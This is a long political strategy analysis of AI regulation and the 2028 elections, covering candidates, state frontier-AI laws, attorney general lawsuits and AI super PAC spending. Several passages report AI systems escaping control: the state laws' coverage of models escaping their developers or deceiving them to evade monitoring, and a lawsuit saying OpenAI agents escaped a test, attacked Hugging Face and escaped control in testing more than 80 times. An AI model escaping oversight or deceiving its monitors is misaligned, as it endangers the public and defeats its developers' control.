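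Rival campaigns can report spending to the DNC, which reviews it and may require a denunciation before the next debate. *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook* (Rahmanan, 2026) notes that the DNC supplies a standard statement for this purpose.

*DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups* (Otterbein, 2026) reported the rule on 23 November, and campaign advisers soon called it "half-baked". They argued that outside groups would spend the money regardless, according to Mother Jones' *The DNC’s new super-PAC pledge has no teeth, and everyone knows it* (2026). Ken Martin, the DNC chair, conceded that the rule was "not a perfect solution". The advisers are right that the party cannot stop the spending, but a group trying to show that AI safeguards are popular has more to lose than most if the candidate it supports has to denounce its advertisement.

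The pledge does not cover advertising about a policy alone or advertising aimed only at a Republican, according to Libnanews' *Élections américaines* (2026). If Public First Action told South Carolinians that Josh Shapiro would stand up to AI companies, Shapiro would have to denounce the advertisement. If it instead said that AI companies should have to report dangerous incidents and urged voters to ask the candidates where they stood, no candidate would have to denounce it. The second advertisement also fits the terms of Anthropic's gifts more easily. But it would help any one candidate less, so the group would have less to offer in return for a commitment.

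Leading the Future faces the same limits in the Democratic race, but neither network faces them in the Republican race, where candidates can welcome a super PAC's help.

Democrats also have political reasons to keep their distance from Public First Action. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders urged them in the spring of 2026 to refuse super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's donations as industry influence, and a rival could cite that respected source to attack any candidate Public First Action supports.

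### Possible Democratic candidates

Many Democrats changed their positions in 2026, so the date of a statement matters.

| Possible candidate | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, New York | December 2025: would not say whether she backed a moratorium on data centres | August 2026: leading the House bill for one; September: co-sponsoring a ban on superintelligence |
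| Rep. Ro Khanna, California | February 2026: seven principles for new technology | August: pause data centres in three states; September: criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
| Gov. JB Pritzker, Illinois | 2019: signed tax breaks for data centres | February 2026: proposed suspending them for two years; September: called for "immediate action" on the threat from AI |
| Gov. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania | 2025: said the state was "all in on AI" | August 2026: order restricting data centres; by December: advanced AI may have to slow down until companies can show it is safe |
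| Gov. Wes Moore, Maryland | 2024: signed a law easing data centre construction | February 2026: new guidelines for data centres; September: AI framework on workers and child safety |
| Gov. Gavin Newsom, California | 2024: vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 | September 2026: signed two AI laws and ordered work on a possible "kill switch" for advanced models |

The governors' earlier positions on data centres come mainly from Axios' *Dems' big AI retreat* (2026), and Ocasio-Cortez's from Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). Most of the September positions are in The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026).

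In August, reporters asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Sanders' call for AI companies to stop building machines that people cannot control. Only one answered directly and none endorsed it, according to Axios' *2028ers dodge Bernie's AI pause* (2026). About half did not reply, including Newsom, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. A questionnaire may therefore also get few direct answers.

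The candidates spoke about AI much more in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders, including Pritzker and Khanna, responded by calling for legislation. Buttigieg said on national television that Sunday that AI "of course" threatened humanity. Public First Action could therefore prepare a short list of presidential commitments for the next alarming event, when candidates will want something to support.

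Politicians who change position this quickly under pressure may change back. Shapiro and Pritzker turned against data centres as voters did, and they became interested in frontier models more recently. The main reason to ask for a written pledge is that it would make it more embarrassing for them to back out.

The candidates also propose different policies. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's AI rules or use them as a minimum standard, which is very close to Public First Action's goal. Khanna wants a federal agency for AI like those for aviation and nuclear power. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would tax leading AI companies to pay for job training and unemployment benefits, and Gallego would use a similar tax to fund public service jobs. Both tax plans address AI's effects on workers but would not make any model safer.

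Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna went furthest in September by co-sponsoring Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, which would also halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator was running and had set clear rules. But Ocasio-Cortez also told supporters that the biggest threat was "the tech oligarchs themselves", which would make her an awkward ally for a group that has taken $40 million from an AI company.

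Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia voted against the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but 98 other senators did too, so his vote is weak evidence of what he would do as president. Ossoff, Buttigieg and Newsom are all worth approaching early because each led both JD Vance and Marco Rubio by a few points in an August 2026 Emerson poll.

### Possible Republican candidates and Trump's changing position

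Vice President JD Vance has been the most consistent of the likely candidates. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned European leaders against burdensome rules and said AI would "never replace human beings". When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, he said their requests for government oversight felt like a "Trojan horse", according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Vance suspects large companies of using regulation to shut out smaller ones.

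A group funded by Anthropic is poorly placed to persuade him otherwise. It could point out that the laws it favours exempt small developers, which answers part of the objection. It would probably do better to let conservatives with no ties to AI companies make the case.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, is a more promising Republican for the group. In late 2025 he said AI could undercut white-collar jobs, NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* reported. By February 2026 he favoured rules to protect consumers from AI harms, according to Axios. In November he was the most notable Republican to have distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Public First Action would still need to know his position on testing frontier models, which is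 a separate issue from consumer protection.

NBC News also counted Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the possible contenders. Public First Action has already raised Hawley's profile by featuring him in advertisements in 2026.

Trump cannot run again, but Republican candidates will need his supporters. His position on AI has been hard to follow. His July 2025 plan said the federal government should not interfere with states' "prudent laws" on AI, but in December he ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court. On 14 September 2026 he called fears about AI a "hoax". By the end of the month he had signed the accord with AI companies and an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Superintelligence".

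In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if he means light or voluntary guardrails.

Republican candidates could use this vagueness to support some safeguards while saying they agree with the president, but Trump might contradict them a week later. Public First Action should therefore expect Republicans to prefer narrow promises on child safety or chip exports, where Trump's supporters are less likely to see a break with him.

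### One party or both?

Public First Action has so far invested in both parties. Its largest announced effort among Republicans is a $15 million project, launched in July 2026, to raise support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

According to Fortune's tally of the closest midterm races, most of the Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost. Public First Action therefore has fewer Republican allies in office than it had hoped for. The losses do not mean that supporting safeguards hurt these candidates, because Republicans of every view on AI lost. A fairer test would compare them with similar Republicans who had taken no position on AI.

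The main argument for continuing in both parties concerns the Senate. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republican senators who vote for it risk a primary challenge, and a bill will have more trouble getting the four or more Republican votes it needs. Sanders and Schneier argued in March that Trump's order against state AI laws had already clarified where each party's factions stood.

A policy that only one party supports is also easier to undo. Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022 with no Republican votes, using a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. Republicans cut many of them back in 2025 by the same method. AI safety duties probably couldn't pass that way, because such bills must be about taxes and spending. Kelly's tax on AI companies might qualify, but a rule requiring companies to report incidents almost certainly would not.

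The argument still has a Republican audience. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described worries about AI "without an anchor in one party". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, advised Trump to listen to religious voters, workers and child-safety campaigners instead of the technology industry. In 2026 the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania both supported pausing new data centres. That position concerns buildings and electricity, though, and a candidate can hold it while opposing any rule on frontier models.

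Another reason to stay bipartisan is that if Vance or another Republican wins, a group that spent 2028 attacking the party will have little access to the people who write executive orders.

Many Democratic strategists instead want a clear contrast between the parties. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described the party turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry just before the midterms. Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of Harris's 2024 campaign, argues that voters did not know which party to trust on AI until Trump gave Democrats the lead.

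People who value bipartisanship for its own sake may underrate this argument. A contrast gives voters a choice on AI, and it can also produce a mandate. A president who campaigned on AI and won could tell reluctant members of their party that voters had asked for a law, and congressional leaders would have a reason to make time for one. Democrats campaigned on health care in 2008 and then passed the Affordable Care Act without Republican votes, and the law survived a determined repeal attempt in 2017.

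But Democrats had 60 votes in the Senate when they passed that law, and they will start 2027 with 56. The strategists also have a stake in the answer, because money that leaves Republican races may go to Democratic ones. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference in November that AI was one of the few issues on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. That supports competing for Republicans at least as much as it supports giving up on them.

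Public First Action does not have to choose between the parties before the primaries. Its separate committees can look for the best candidate in each party, within the limits of the Democratic pledge. In 2027 it could publish the commitments it wants, ask every candidate to make them, and announce that it will support a nominee in the general election only if that nominee accepts them and the other refuses. This would give Republican candidates a fair chance to earn its support.

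One risk of this approach is that Republicans may see the standard as a Democratic policy, particularly if only Democrats meet it. Advertising has its smallest effects in presidential general elections, so endorsing a nominee could lose the group its access to the other party while winning very few votes. Unless the nominees differ sharply, the group's spending would have more effect in the primaries.

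### Other groups preparing for 2028

Several other organisations want candidates to support AI rules. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that Flaherty co-founded, spent $6.5 million on pro-regulation candidates in the midterms. In November it began researching how to talk to voters about AI, with initial funding of $1.1 million. It does not need to keep Republicans' trust. If it publishes its findings, Public First Action could use them.

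Guardrails Action relies more on threats. In an October letter, it warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). This pressure could make Public First Action's requests look moderate, or make candidates tired of all such requests.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the Public First network backed for Congress, is also trying to shape Democrats' approach to AI for 2028. He lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same state AI law as Bores (WYSU, 2026), so the defeat was a smaller setback for AI regulation than for Bores. Leading the Future's attacks made Bores well known, which may help him get a hearing from presidential campaigns.

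Anthropic is building its own team to work with presidential candidates in both parties. The team's leader is to teach candidates and their advisers about AI policy "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives for those conversations, and plan for the platforms, conventions and transition, according to a job description that Forlini quoted in October. The team will also run the company's political funding programme. Bruce Freed, head of the Center for Political Accountability, said he had not seen a company set up such a formal effort before. He saw it as an attempt to shape or prevent regulation.

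The team's staff will work for Anthropic, which sells AI and needs good relations with the next administration, and they will mainly try to persuade the candidates themselves. Public First Action is legally separate from Anthropic and mostly tries to influence politicians through voters. The Democrats' debate pledge restricts advertising by super PACs and advocacy nonprofits but not briefings by a company's employees. Under these rules, a candidate can meet privately with Anthropic without consequences but would have to denounce a supportive advertisement from Public First Action, which Anthropic funds.

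## Choosing races for governor, attorney general and state legislature

California, New York and Illinois have the only binding American rules aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. The three states have about a fifth of the country's population, but lawmakers estimate that they make up roughly 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Their laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois law, said the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework".

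State politicians can therefore regulate companies far outside their own states. The importance of each of the three state offices in Public First Action's memo depends on what it can do about AI and when it is next up for election.

### Legislatures write the rules

The three laws share most of their wording. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

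| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What they publish | A report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as New York |
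| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

These terms come from the laws' texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They also come from a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). WTOP News reported that New York requires a single audit, but lawmakers dropped audits from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

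None of the laws sets a standard for how safe a model must be. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework, which explains how it will decide whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if it is. A company that breaks a promise in its framework risks a penalty, but the violation is much harder to catch if the promise was vague. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is any good.

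The reporting rules are also narrow. Under all three laws, losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Requiring reports of more kinds of incident might therefore achieve more than shortening California's deadline from 15 days to three.

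Legislators settle most of these details before the final vote. California's SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030 and put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $100 million in revenue. Its sponsors removed the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million to address opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee had passed an earlier version 10–0. Illinois then adopted annual audits in a bill that its House passed unanimously.

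With votes that lopsided, electing one more supporter would not have changed whether the Illinois bill passed, but a sponsor or committee chair who insisted on audits could have changed the contents of the California bill. Public First Action should therefore look for candidates likely to write bills or run the relevant committees, even in safe seats, where the real contest is the primary. It also needs to replace state legislators who leave with its help. Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047 in California, and Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, both ran for Congress in 2026 with the network's support.

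City and county races offer little compared with state races. California's law overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models, though both states oppose similar preemption by Congress.

### Governors sign, weaken or veto

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required AI developers to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

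In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He added that it ignored whether a model was used for high-risk work, and applied strict standards even to basic tasks if a large system performed them. But he accepted that rules for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

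A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also determines which models it covers by computing power and places its main duties only on companies with high revenue, so the objection about size cannot fully explain the veto. SB 53 doesn't require developers to build in a way to shut models down, and it creates no new liability for the harm a model causes. These differences probably made it much easier to sign.

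New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got changes to the RAISE Act without vetoing it. New York governors often agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards, through what is called a chapter amendment. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Hochul signed it on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her approval message, in which she listed the agreed changes and wrote, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

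The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment cut both by 90% and replaced much of the text with California's, but left out the whistleblower protections that California and Illinois have. Legislators did keep the 72-hour deadline, and the final law created an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, to carry it out. Without the governor's agreement, the bill might not have become law.

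A governor's position on frontier models can be harder to determine than their position on states' rights. On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve state authority over AI. Its AI council has two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). But the governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

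A governor could support all of that and still let Congress replace a law like SB 53. Public First Action should ask candidates for governor whether they would sign a bill on frontier models, and what changes they would demand before signing.

### Attorneys general enforce and sue

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Customers who think a developer has ignored its framework cannot sue under these laws. If the attorney general has other priorities, a company can break the law at little risk.

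Attorneys general can also act where no AI law exists. Every state has a general law against deceptive or unfair business practices, which covers chatbots as it does cars or toys. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for twelve-year-olds while its own tests show that it gives children advice on self-harm, the attorney general can sue the company under that law for deceptive advertising.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), most of them Republicans, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They accuse the company of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety and designing it to encourage emotional dependence. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving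 models until OpenAI adds safeguards (TheWrap, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*), a restriction that goes further than any state AI law.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, so the suits may partly concern an older product. But Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* also reports that Meta agreed that month to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Hashim and Irwin noted that the eight suits are modeled on New Mexico's case against Meta.

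California's suit of 16 November is more directly about frontier models. It concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

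California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was in force by then, but the suit relies on two older, general laws. These are the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum penalty. The state also wants court orders making OpenAI change its conduct and give up any profits from it. The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, so SB 53's reporting duty may not have applied.

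No court has ruled on the California case. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. General law is also limited because a company that promises little about safety is harder to accuse of deception, and courts usually act only after something has gone wrong.

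OpenAI's reply should also interest Public First Action, because Bonta said in September that his office was looking closely at Anthropic too. An attorney general elected with the group's help could sue Anthropic, its largest known donor. Backing a candidate who promised to treat every developer alike would be good evidence of the group's independence.

Attorneys general in both parties were pursuing AI companies before the group set out its plan. In 2025 California Attorney General Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 companies, including Anthropic, about chatbots and children, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. In June 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general became the first attorney general to sue OpenAI. Candidates for attorney general may therefore differ little on child safety, and are more likely to differ in how they plan to investigate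 unsafe testing.

### Which offices are on the ballot

Most states set their election years by law, so the calendar is known except for special elections to fill vacancies. The notes on data centres cover well-known concentrations and large projects, and are not a ranking.

| Year and state | Governor | Attorney general | Why it matters for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2027** | | | |
| Kentucky | Yes | Yes | |
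| Louisiana | Yes | Yes | Very large Meta data centre |
| Mississippi | Yes | Yes | Large Amazon and xAI data centres |
| **2028** | | | |
| Delaware | Yes | No | |
| Indiana | Yes | Yes | Large Amazon data centre complex used by Anthropic; governor co-leads the governors' AI council |
| Missouri | Yes | Yes | Disputes over data centres |
| Montana | Yes | Yes | Attorney general is suing OpenAI |
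| New Hampshire | Yes | No | |
| North Carolina | Yes | Yes | Many data centres; governor on the AI council |
| North Dakota | Yes | No | Large data centres |
| Oregon | No | Yes | Many data centres |
| Pennsylvania | No | Yes | Data centres; Republican-sponsored chatbot bill in 2026 |
| Utah | Yes | Yes | Republican-sponsored frontier bill in 2026; governor on the AI council |
| Vermont | Yes | Yes | |
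| Washington | Yes | Yes | Microsoft, Amazon and many data centres |
| West Virginia | Yes | Yes | Attorney general is suing OpenAI |

Most legislatures start new sessions in January 2027, so many of the bills that will matter in 2028 do not exist yet. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania bill that would require safeguards against chatbots encouraging violence or self-harm. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Tracy Pennycuick, was only "mildly interested" in what Washington was doing because "it just takes too long".

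Voters in Louisiana, Mississippi, New Jersey and Virginia will also elect legislators in 2027. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, so it is an obvious place to test a campaign on AI before the presidential year. Public First Action has promised to support candidates in 2027, and state elections give it more opportunities to do so than federal ones.

Most states, including California, New York and Illinois, will elect legislators in 2028. Those three will not elect governors or attorneys general that year, so Public First Action could help choose the legislators who amend the main state AI laws, but not the governors who sign the amendments or the attorneys general who enforce the laws.

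Attorney general races can also affect who later becomes governor. Josh Stein of North Carolina, Bob Ferguson of Washington and Patrick Morrisey of West Virginia were all attorneys general immediately before becoming governor.

### A simple way to rank the races

A campaign dollar is worth more when it is more likely to change who wins, and when the change of winner matters more for AI policy. The group could score each race from 0 to 3 on three questions:

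- **Power:** How much can the office do about AI in that state?
- **Difference:** How far apart are the candidates on what they would do?
- **Closeness:** How likely is it that either could win?

It would then give the race a cost from 1 (cheap) to 3 (expensive) and calculate:

*score = power × difference × closeness ÷ cost*

The method multiplies the first three numbers because a zero on any of them makes the spending nearly useless. Addition would rank a powerful office (3) with sharply different candidates (3) but no real contest (0) above a modest race with scores of 2, 1 and 2, by 6 points to 5. Multiplication gives them 0 and 4, correctly ranking the modest race as the better use of money even before counting the cost.

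The results for North Carolina and Utah below are only an illustration. Nobody knows yet who the 2028 candidates will be, so every race gets a 2 for difference. The other scores are rough judgements, partly based on the 2024 election results.

| Race | Power | Difference | Closeness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah governor, Republican primary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8.0 |
| North Carolina attorney general, general election | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6.0 |
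| North Carolina governor, general election | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Utah governor, general election | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |

All four races in North Carolina and Utah get a 2 for power because neither state has a frontier AI law like California's, though both governors could sign one and North Carolina's attorney general can sue under general law. North Carolina's attorney general won by about three points in 2024. Its governor won by about 15, but scandals around the Republican nominee widened that margin, so the next race may be closer. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, won the Republican primary by about nine points and the general election by about 24.

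Utah's first place depends on how much the two leading Republicans differ on a frontier bill. If both said they would veto it, the difference and the score would both fall to 0. If they differed only slightly, the score would be 4, below that of North Carolina's attorney general race. Public First Action should therefore get answers to its questionnaire before it commits money. It should also ask whether its support would hurt, since a Utah Republican may not welcome help from a group with a large donor in San Francisco.

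The cost scale of 1 to 3 is also too crude to show that a primary for a state legislative seat can cost a small fraction of a governor's race, so a real ranking should use dollar estimates. That could change the ranking in Utah, where the 2026 frontier bill failed in the legislature before Cox had to decide whether to sign it. A few Republican primaries for the 29-member state Senate might do more for the next version of the bill than the race for governor.

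### What limits the strategy

Of the ten most populous states, only North Carolina elects a governor in 2028, and only North Carolina and Pennsylvania elect an attorney general. Texas, Florida, Ohio, Georgia and Michigan elect both in midterm years, as do the three states with frontier laws. The governors and attorneys general these states elected in 2026 will normally serve until early 2031. Until then, Public First Action can use Anthropic's restricted gifts to lobby them, but it cannot threaten to oppose them in an election unless they run for another office.

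Federal preemption could also make some of these offices matter less after the group has spent money on them. In late November 2026, according to Townhall, Representative Jay Obernolte still said Congress could pass a preemption package before the end of the year. Under the White House framework, state legislators and governors would lose much of their power over frontier models, but attorneys general could still bring many of their cases under general consumer protection law.

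The framework could block some of their cases. Some of the October complaints allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violence, and the framework's bar on penalising developers for other people's crimes could apply to them. OpenAI could argue that California's suit over unsafe testing is an attempt to regulate AI development, which the framework would leave to the federal government. A state's claim that a company lied to parents about its product would be much easier to defend.

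The California, New York and Illinois laws could lose some of their force even without preemption. All three let a developer meet certain duties by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. This option covers incident reporting in California and New York, while in Illinois it can cover the whole law, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable outside audits.

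State offices would still have some influence while Congress decides. *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 nearly half the country's attorneys general asked congressional leaders to regulate AI immediately without overriding state laws. Until Congress settles the question, attorney general races are the safer investment, because attorneys general would probably keep more of their power over AI companies under a federal law than legislatures would.

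## Backing candidates and countering the industry's spending

Public First Action plans to pay for campaigns that help supporters of AI safeguards in 2028 and to fight the industry's super PACs, as it did in the 2026 midterms. The Public First network spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, NDTV Profit reported on 7 November. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided.

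One of the undecided races was for a Senate seat in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The other may have been Montana's First District, which *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed as too close to call on 4 November. The network's candidate there, Aaron Flint, lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Leading the Future's final total of wins is therefore between 41 and 43, and at most 42 if Montana was the second undecided race.

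Federal filings account for much less money than either network's total. By 1 December, Public First's Democratic super PAC had reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures (money spent openly for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign), according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. Its Republican super PAC had reported $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The combined $26.4 million is well under half of what the group says it spent. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the rival network's independent expenditures at $37.3 million across 50 races. Outsiders can check only these federally reported amounts. The larger totals may also include policy advertising, state campaigns and gifts to other groups.

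### Why 85% is not clearly better than 59%

A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, told an industry newsletter that it had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

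The same habit of backing safe candidates could explain the whole gap in win rates between the two AI networks. In total, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. As a hypothetical breakdown, suppose 39 of Leading the Future's candidates were safe and all won, while two of the other nine won close races. Suppose also that six of Public First's candidates were safe and all won, while four of the other 11 won close races. Public First would then have won 36% of its close races and Leading the Future 22%, even though Leading the Future's overall win rate was far higher.

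Some victories also don't show whether either network's spending worked. Both spent money on Kevin Hern, the Trump-endorsed favourite in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, so a win for him would count for both. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes Leading the Future's support for Hern and for Julia Letlow, the front-runner in Louisiana.

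By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First supported except Alex Bores, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A primary win nearly guarantees election in a safe district but not in a competitive one, and several of these winners lost in November.

The networks put most of their money into primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The November results are therefore weak evidence of what either network's advertising can do. Public First's phrase "crushing blow" refers to an election in which, by Stan's account, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million after the primaries, mostly on safe seats.

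The national swing to Democrats also distorts both networks' records. Half of Leading the Future's reported spending supported Republicans. About 70% of Public First's reported money outside the Bores race went through its Republican super PAC, and it looks like a mainly Democratic spender only when that race is included. Both networks therefore backed Republicans who might have won in another year and Democrats who would have won this year without help.

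#### Counting dollars

Public First's record looks worse when each result is weighted by the money spent on it. Besides Bores, it backed two other candidates who lost, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, after helping both win Republican primaries. It spent about $17.6 million on the three, including advertising against one of Singer's primary opponents, based on Transformer's figure for Bores and Citation Needed's *Public First* for the other two. Leading the Future spent about $7.7 million on four candidates known to have lost (Darline Graham, Jesse Jackson Jr., Laurie Buckhout and Flint).

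| Measure | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total claimed or reported in the press | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Independent expenditures in filings | $26.4 million | $37.3 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), two undecided |
| Share of filed spending on the Bores race | 57% | 22% |
| Share of filed spending on known losers | At least 67% | At least 21% |
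| The same, leaving out the Bores race | At least 23% | At least 26% |

Apart from the Bores race, the networks did about equally badly. Public First's losing share would probably rise more in a complete count, because this one omits four of its seven losing candidates.

A fairer score would compare each result with the candidate's chance of winning before the network began spending, which could be estimated from forecasters' race ratings. The network would gain 0.05 points if a candidate with a 95% chance won. For a candidate with a 30% chance, it would gain 0.7 points for a win and lose 0.3 for a loss. Twenty wins by 95% favourites would then earn one point, less than the 1.4 points from two wins by 30% underdogs.

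Even a high score would not prove that the money caused the wins, because in a year like 2026 nearly every Democrat does better than early forecasts suggest. A better test would compare each candidate with others from the same party, in similar districts, whom neither network supported.

### Four races

#### Bores in New York

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Public First spent $15.03 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

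Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and Bores still lost, so the result is poor evidence that more money would have won him the race. When both sides advertise this heavily, most voters have already seen many ads from each, and spending another million dollars changes few votes. The result is also weak evidence that Leading the Future defeated him, because nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

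The House primary took 57% of the money that Public First's two party-based super PACs reported spending, or about a quarter of the $63 million total. Carson, the group's Democratic co-founder, had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. NDTV Profit counted 17 congressional candidates that the group had backed. State races may account for part of the difference, but the primary clearly used money that could have gone to many other races.

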